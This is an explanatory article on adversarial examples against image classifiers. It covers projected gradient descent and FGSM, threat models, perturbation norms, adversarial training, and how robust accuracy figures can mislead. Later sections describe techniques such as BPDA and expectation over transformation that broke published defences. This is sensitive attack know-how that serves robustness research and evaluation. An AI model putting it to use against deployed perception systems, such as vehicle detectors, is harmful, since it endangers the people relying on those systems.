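# Projected gradient descent attacks as a worst-case test for image classifiers, and what they leave out about physical attacks on vehicles

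## Adversarial examples and the idea of a worst-case test

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. In an image, the change to the pixels can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers use such inputs to test image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. The standard way to find them is projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that changes the pixels in small steps, each meant to increase the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Research papers call the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack its worst-case or robust accuracy. Cars with cameras also depend on image recognition, but someone who wants to mislead a car can rarely edit the pixels and has to put something in front of the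 camera instead. There are arguments on both sides about how much the digital test reveals about that danger.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The numbers usually run from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Written in a row, these values form a list, x. A 32 × 32 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

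CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. MNIST is an older and easier collection of greyscale handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. ImageNet is much harder, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

A classifier is a function from the list of values to a list of scores, one per class. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes a raw score for each class. Softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the answer. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input and returns ten. The computation depends on the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training and are written together as θ.

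The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, θ. The training program decides which way to adjust them by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain that an attacker instead holds θ fixed and searches over the input. The attacker therefore uses the gradient with respect to the image, a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. A positive number means that raising that value a little raises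 the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it a little does. Backpropagation computes this gradient as well as the one used in training.

### The discovery

By 2004, people had fooled simple linear spam filters with altered messages. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that deep networks could be fooled too. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They could only solve this problem approximately, but for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label a series of quite different photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1,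 less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method, also in 2013.

The networks tolerated random noise much better than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST images, the digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

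The changes also carried over from one network to another. The group split MNIST's training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and built adversarial examples against one network trained on the first half. A network with a different architecture trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of these examples, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. When the group strengthened the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that strength caused errors in under 3% of cases. So the weakness was not just an accident of one training run, although the weaker perturbations were much less effective on the other networks than on the original.

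### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) follow the usual division of a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

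An attacker may want the classifier to give any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Carlini and colleagues note that the literature often invokes attackers who target road signs, but that real adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the current official terms for what an attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the target model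 trains a substitute, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and tries the resulting inputs on the target.

Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators assume it because it allows the strongest attacks and therefore, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the most accurate measure of a defence. The choice also follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands every black-box attack within that limit, but the reverse does not hold.

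*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD with full access to the network, and to 64.2% under perturbations from an independently trained copy. Perturbations from a copy trained only on ordinary images reduced it only to 86.0%, so a test that used those alone would have made the network seem nearly immune.

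The test must also specify what the attacker can change. Most research on images assumes that the attacker edits pixel values directly, though Carlini and colleagues observe that this assumption often goes unstated. Without a further limit, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers usually limit the size of the perturbation δ, which is the change that the attacker adds to the original image x. The altered image is x + δ, and the size of δ must not exceed a perturbation budget ε.

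A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and four are in common use. The last two columns of the table show the size of two changes to a CIFAR-10 image under each norm. One change shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255, a common budget for this dataset, and the other raises a single value from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | All values shift by 8/255 | One value goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
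| ℓ∞ | largest single change, max \|δᵢ\| | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²) | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, Σ \|δᵢ\| | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | number of values that differ | 3,072 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a faint change across the whole image but not a single bright dot, while an ℓ0 budget of ten values allows the dot but not the faint change. (ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is usually called one. Some researchers count whole pixels instead of values.) The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses a handwritten 7 to show that ℓ∞ suits slight variations in brightness across the whole digit but not a white dot beside it. A sticker on a sign is more like the dot than the faint change. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms perfectly measures how alike two images look to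 a person, but they rely on earlier work suggesting that such norms are a reasonable approximation.

### Average case and worst case

The usual test of a classifier measures its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images not used in training that it classifies correctly. This is an average-case test. It remains one if the tester adds random noise to the images, because the noise is also only a sample of what might happen.

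In a worst-case test, the question for each image is whether any allowed change at all produces an error. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Mądry and colleagues write the contrast in terms of the loss, with S for the set of allowed perturbations and E for the average over images and their labels:

average-case risk = E [ L(θ, x, y) ]

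worst-case risk = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The second line still averages over the images, taking the worst case separately for each one. Robust accuracy therefore measures how the model does on typical images under the worst allowed change, and doesn't show how it does on unusual images.

Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a tester could hardly tell the system from one that never fails. An adversary who deliberately searches for the failure may find it quickly. If a capable adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is also strong evidence against accidental failures of the same kind, so even people with no interest in security have a reason to run the test.

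A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of an average, but the worst case is usually infeasible to compute exactly. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move up or down by as many as eight brightness steps. That gives up to 17 options per value, or up to about 10 to the power 3,780 altered versions of one picture. An attack such as PGD searches only part of this set. If it finds a version that the classifier gets wrong, that proves the classifier can be fooled on that picture, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

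The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues suggest that it is unsurprising for a model to do well on average and terribly in the worst case. Standard training minimises the average loss, and that objective has no term for an adversary.

### Why a chosen change does so much more than noise

The gap is easiest to see in a model that multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds the results, giving a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

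Suppose each value can change by at most ε. An attacker who knows the weights raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. Every change then raises the score, and the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the largest possible within the limit. With 3,072 weights that average 0.01 in absolute value and ε = 8/255, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96.

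If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, about half of the terms push the score up and half push it down, so the expected total is zero. The terms rarely cancel exactly, so the total still varies. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, although both move each value by ε.

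Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that told MNIST threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after the worst-case change with ε = 0.25. The factor of 55 is not peculiar to linear models. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if the boundary between the classes does not curve too much, random noise must be roughly √d times as large in ℓ2 as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label of an image with d values. For MNIST √d is 28, which is consistent with the network still reading half of the digits under noise sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes.

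Goodfellow and his co-authors went further and proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around any given image. This proposal has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test on a common type of network, which consists of many linear pieces joined together. The researchers found more joins along the direction of attack than along random directions, and the original and adversarial images were on different pieces. The linear score shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Theorists are still working on an explanation, most recently for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

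### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. That suits CIFAR-10, where each image has a single label. A street scene may contain several cars, a cyclist and a distant stop sign, and a vehicle's software has to identify and locate them. It therefore runs the camera images through a detector, a model that returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score.

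Detectors can fail in ways that classifiers cannot. A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. Detectors are also harder to fool than classifiers. In discussing ShapeShifter, an early physical attack on detectors, Vassilev and colleagues explain that a detector examines many candidate boxes at different scales, so the attacker has to defeat the classification in several of them at once. The perturbation must also survive changes in distance, angle and lighting, and the limits of the camera. Vehicles work from video, so the detector gets another image of the same sign, from slightly closer, a fraction of a second after misreading a frame.

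## How projected gradient descent finds a perturbation

For an image x with correct label y, an attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S

As before, S is the set of perturbations within the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues placed this problem inside a larger one that covers attack and defence together, the min-max objective:

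min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing δ for each image. The trainer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep the loss low even for the attacker's best δ. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. PGD is a method for solving the inner problem, and training can also use it to solve the outer one.

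### From one step to many

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function replaces each value with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the attack on the linear score from the previous section, with the gradient in place of the weights. The attack needs one gradient computation per image. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner point out that Goodfellow's group designed it for speed rather than to find the best perturbation.

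The trouble is that a gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the program computes it. In a deep network, the best direction for a pixel can change long before the pixel has moved by ε. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps, computing a new gradient after each one and keeping the total change within the budget. PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, also starts from a random point. Its update is

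δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns δ to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, a run goes as follows:

1. The program draws a random starting perturbation, with each value of δ between −ε and ε.
2. It computes the gradient at the altered image, x + δ. This takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.
3. It keeps only the sign of each value in the gradient.
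4. It moves each value of δ by α in the direction of that sign.
5. It projects δ onto the ℓ∞ ball, the set of perturbations in which no value exceeds ε in size. Values above ε become ε, and values below −ε become −ε.
6. It clips the altered image to valid pixel values, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
7. It goes back to the gradient computation, until it has taken the planned number of steps.

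An evaluator can then restart the attack from other random points. The image counts as misclassified if any run makes the classifier choose a wrong label. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants.

The sign in step 3 suits an ℓ∞ budget. The loss is nearly linear over such a short distance, so moving every value by the full α raises the loss most, as with the linear score. A step along the raw gradient would mostly change the few pixels with the largest entries. This may not be the whole explanation. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) write in *WITCHcraft* that the advantage of signs over raw gradients has long puzzled researchers, and suggest that the abrupt steps help an attack leave places where the gradient is small.

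Projection means moving to the nearest allowed point. Under ℓ∞, each pixel value has its own allowed interval, so the program can clip the values one by one. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that clipping to the budget ε and the pixel range together is an exact projection onto the images that satisfy both limits. For example, a pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, even if ε is 0.03.

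### A run worked by hand

Take an image with only two pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.50), and a linear classifier with the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3

The classifier is right when s is positive, and on the unaltered image s = 0.2. The budget is ε = 0.10, the step size is α = 0.04, and the random start is δ = (0.03, −0.05).

The loss rises as the score falls. Raising x₁ raises the score and raising x₂ lowers it, so the loss gradient is negative for x₁ and positive for x₂. The gradient's signs are (−1, +1) at every point, so each step adds (−0.04, +0.04).

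| Step | δ before projection | δ after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.03, −0.05) | 0.31 |
| 1 | (−0.01, −0.01) | (−0.01, −0.01) | 0.19 |
| 2 | (−0.05, 0.03) | (−0.05, 0.03) | 0.07 |
| 3 | (−0.09, 0.07) | (−0.09, 0.07) | −0.05 |
| 4 | (−0.13, 0.11) | (−0.10, 0.10) | −0.10 |

The random start happens to make the classifier more confident than it was on the original image. The label flips at step 3. Step 4 moves both values past the budget, and projection brings them back to the corner of the allowed square. A fifth step would overshoot and come back to the same corner. The altered image, (0.40, 0.60), is within the valid range, so clipping has no effect.

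No allowed perturbation lowers the score further. By the rule for linear scores in the previous section, the largest possible shift is 0.10 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, which takes the score from 0.2 to −0.1. FGSM would have reached the same corner in a single step from the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their method is exact for a linear classifier of this kind, so PGD's extra steps don't improve the attack here.

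With an ℓ2 budget, the step and the projection both change. The program divides the gradient by its length and moves a distance α in that direction, so a pixel with a large effect on the loss changes more than one with a small effect. If δ is then longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. For example, the perturbation (−0.13, 0.11) has length 0.17, and shrinking it to length 0.10 gives (−0.076, 0.065) instead of the corner. The worst ℓ2 perturbation for this classifier is (−0.089, 0.045), in which x₁ moves twice as far as x₂ because its weight is twice as large. This perturbation lowers the score to −0.024, which is just enough to flip the label.

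### Why a deep network offers no such guarantee

In the linear example, every starting point leads to the same corner because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the signs change from one input to another. The loss has many local maxima, which are points where every small allowed step lowers the loss, and PGD stops at whichever one it reaches.

A single pixel value is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the budget is again 0.10 and the score is

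s = 0.2 − max(δ, −5δ − 0.24)

A network with a few units can compute this function. For δ above −0.04, the score falls as δ increases, so PGD moves up to δ = 0.10, where the score is 0.1 and the label is still correct. For δ below −0.04, the score falls as δ decreases, so PGD moves down to δ = −0.10, where the score is −0.06 and the label is wrong. A random start between −0.10 and 0.10 has a 30% chance of leading to the error. FGSM starts at δ = 0, so it always misses the error. Ten independent random starts have about a 3% chance of all missing it.

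Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the general case in the same way. Each adversarial example has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it. With one random start, the chance of success is the share of the allowed set that these basins cover. For a real image, the basins lie in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and no formula gives their size.

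### The restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters in practice. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image, continuing every run until the loss levelled off. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks they had trained to resist attack.

For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range. The end points, however, lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above its level at a random point. The runs had therefore found many separate local maxima with nearly equal losses.

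From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much higher peaks than PGD does. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD also resists other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which asks for security only against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

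Later descriptions sometimes drop that qualification. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says Mądry's group argued that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation within the threat model. The experiment doesn't establish that. All the runs used the same method, so their agreement shows that the method gives consistent results, but they would probably all have missed a worse point with a tiny basin. If one start in a million led to such a point, 100,000 starts would still miss it about 90% of the time. There is no general proof either. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* notes that it is unknown whether the loss that PGD reaches converges to the true maximum.

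For small networks, it is possible to check whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. Tjeng and colleagues did this for networks built from linear pieces by translating the question into a mixed integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver either produces an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For five combinations of network and budget on MNIST, they got an answer for every test digit. The percentages below include digits that the network misread without any attack.

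| Training method | ε | Errors found by PGD | True worst-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Certified bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Certified bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Certified bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Certified bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the smallest budget PGD missed little, but at ε = 0.4 it missed almost ten percentage points. It was most likely to fail on digits whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues warned that someone could train a network to push its adversarial examples towards the edge of the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD when it wasn't.

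The large gap doesn't directly refute Mądry's group, because it arose in a network whose training minimised a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss, and which misread 26% of the digits even without an attack. For the network trained with PGD, the gap was 0.7 points, although at a small budget. Exact checking is also slow. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search with a different exact solver on ten digits, and some of the searches still ran out of time.

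The best evidence for Mądry's own networks comes from stronger attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested the MNIST network with Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients. Accuracy fell to 88.6%, against 90.6% under the paper's two improved versions of PGD. The conjecture covers only gradient attacks, so this result doesn't contradict it, but the worst case is worse than those gradient attacks found. On the CIFAR-10 network, all the paper's attacks together brought accuracy down to 44.0%, so the 45.8% that Mądry's group had measured with 20 steps of PGD was a good estimate. For other models, PGD estimates have been off by tens of points, often because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them.

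### What the settings change

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01 as their standard attack. For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, with steps of 2. They took seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. On MNIST they also varied the number of steps and starts against a single network:

| Steps per run | Runs per image | Gradient computations | Accuracy under attack |
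|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The network and the budget are the same in every row, yet the share of digits the network misclassifies rises from 6.8% to 10.7%. Chiang and colleagues found a similar effect on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group released. Its accuracy was 47.0% after one run of 20 steps, 45.3% after one run of 100 steps, and 45.2% after ten runs of 20 steps. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attack settings.

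More steps help only up to a point. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. A level loss curve also doesn't show that a model is robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete PGD runs on 3,000 clothing images per model and found similar average loss curves for two networks with quite different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better. Durgule used 20 steps of ε/4 each, with three restarts when measuring accuracy, which is typical of current practice.

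The step size has to match the number of steps. A pixel value may need to travel 2ε, from one end of its interval to the other. On CIFAR-10, where the interval spans 16 brightness levels, the seven training steps cover at most 14. When Mądry and colleagues tested other budgets, they took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which add up to 2.5ε and so can cross the whole interval. If the steps are too large, the attack can jump back and forth across a peak in the loss. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress slows, resuming from the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD set-ups on 32 of 43 networks. Average accuracy was only slightly lower under Auto-PGD, at 54.0%, than under the ordinary set-up that most often did best, at 54.8%.

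Changing the loss function mattered more in the same comparison. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the network predicts whichever class has the highest probability. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the loss is 0.92 and the prediction is still correct. If the correct class has 45% and a single wrong class has 55%, the loss is only 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore choose a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct over one that changes it.

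A margin loss avoids this by comparing the raw scores, z, directly:

margin loss = (largest z among the wrong classes) − (z of the correct class)

The margin loss is the highest raw score among the wrong classes minus the raw score of the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Carlini and Wagner introduced a loss of this type, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists it beside cross-entropy as one of the two typical choices for PGD. It also helps against very confident networks, where cross-entropy can fail. When the probability of the correct class is almost 1, the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's answers.

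Across Croce and Hein's 43 networks, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered average accuracy under ordinary PGD from 54.8% to 50.4%. But the margin loss isn't always stronger, so a careful evaluator runs both. Against Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps with the margin loss left 46.8% accuracy, one point more than 20 steps with cross-entropy.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training addresses the outer problem. For each batch of training images, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels. It computes new perturbations for the next batch because the weights have changed.

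Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating the altered images as ordinary training data. If δ* is the worst allowed perturbation for the current weights, a small adjustment to the weights that lowers the loss at x + δ* also lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient there isn't zero. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and a true maximum, but common networks have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue that each update still reduces the loss at PGD's adversarial example, and in their experiments the loss under attack fell steadily during training. Their argument doesn't cover worse perturbations that PGD missed, so in Tjeng and colleagues' terms, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

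The attack used in training makes a great difference. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM images in 2014, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then compared three ways of training the same wide CIFAR-10 network:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
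|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained with FGSM classified FGSM images more accurately than ordinary ones, but had no resistance to PGD. FGSM produces a narrow range of perturbations, and the network had fitted only those. Training with PGD gave real resistance, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by eight percentage points. It also required a large enough network. In the MNIST experiments, very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

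Training with PGD also takes more computing time, because each PGD step needs its own gradient computation before the program can update the weights. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that, on two graphics processors, training with seven steps took about seven times as long as ordinary training. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), training a wide network on CIFAR-10 this way took about four days on one processor. That paper proposes a faster method, in which a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the image. The program trains on the same batch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up.

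*Fast is better than free* (2020) returned to training with a single FGSM step, but from a random start, and found that this could work as well as PGD training. The training took minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet. In Croce and Hein's tests, the paper's CIFAR-10 network kept 43.2% accuracy, close to the 44.0% of Mądry's network. Using a single step therefore does not by itself explain why FGSM training failed in the table above.

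The most robust networks are still trained with several attack steps, and on far more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks with ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255, so each update took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, three points above the previous record, under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks.

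## What a robust accuracy figure shows and how it can mislead

Accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a classifier still gets 47% of the CIFAR-10 test images right under PGD, a better search may turn some of those into errors, but it can't undo the errors PGD has already found. The PGD result alone is therefore consistent with any true robust accuracy from zero to 47%.

An evaluator with several attacks should pool their results, counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends this over reporting the accuracy under the single strongest attack. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the pooled accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many of the same images they fool.

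### Proofs and the lower bound

Unlike a failed attack, a proof can show that an image is safe. For the two-pixel classifier in the previous section, a perturbation within a budget of 0.05 can lower the score by at most 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, from 0.2 to 0.05. The score stays positive, so no perturbation within this budget changes the label.

For a deep network, a verifier can compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit could take under any allowed perturbation. If the bottom of the correct class's score range is above the top of every other class's range, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify the image. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the verifier finds no proof for some images that no allowed attack could change. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

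Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. They add that lower bounds are often far too pessimistic, especially for networks that weren't trained to be provably robust. Their public ranking of robust models, also called RobustBench, therefore measures only upper bounds.

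One network in that ranking also has a published lower bound on its accuracy under attack. According to RobustBench, it classifies 32.64% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and its provable accuracy is 32.24%. That leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test images on which the attacks failed but no proof rules out a successful one. The tradeoff is low accuracy on unaltered images, at 44.73%. The network that Mądry's group trained with PGD has almost the same accuracy, 44.04%, on images under attack, but without a proof.

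Randomised smoothing can also provide a guarantee, by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a vote. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes its guarantees as real but limited, because they typically cover perturbations smaller than those people fail to notice and the method needs much more computation. Nearly all published robust accuracy figures are therefore upper bounds, and a weak attack makes them too high.

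### Gradient masking

Too few steps or a badly scaled loss can make the bound too high, but an evaluator can correct both by running the attack for longer or changing the loss. Gradient masking is harder to deal with because its cause can be anywhere in the model's computation, and the designers may not know it is there.

Athalye and his co-authors studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and called the effect obfuscated gradients. They found three causes. A defence may include a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that each run gives a different gradient. Or it may repeat a computation so many times that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows too large to use during backpropagation.

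The simplest case is a defence that rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the two-pixel classifier, s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3. A tiny change to x₁ or x₂ almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD started at the original image, (0.50, 0.50), stays there, and the evaluator records a success for the defence. But the adversarial example from the previous section, (0.40, 0.60), still works because rounding leaves it unchanged, with a score of −0.1.

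Athalye and colleagues solve this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the step that causes the problem. A defence that cleans an image has to return something close to what it received, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. In the example, this restores the signs (−1, +1), and PGD reaches the corner as before. The gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

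When a defense makes random choices, the attack averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attack can get around long repeated computations by searching over a different set of variables, from which the image can be computed directly.

Athalye's group tried these techniques on nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers had claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the designers had set. The table compares the original and later results for four of the defences.

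| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image cleaning, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-step scale. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial examples. They knew that ordinary PGD could not handle the encoding, so they wrote a special attack, but it was weak. They also used this attack for adversarial training, and the resulting network had little resistance to other attacks. Its robust accuracy was 30%, compared with about 50%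 for adversarial training without the encoding.

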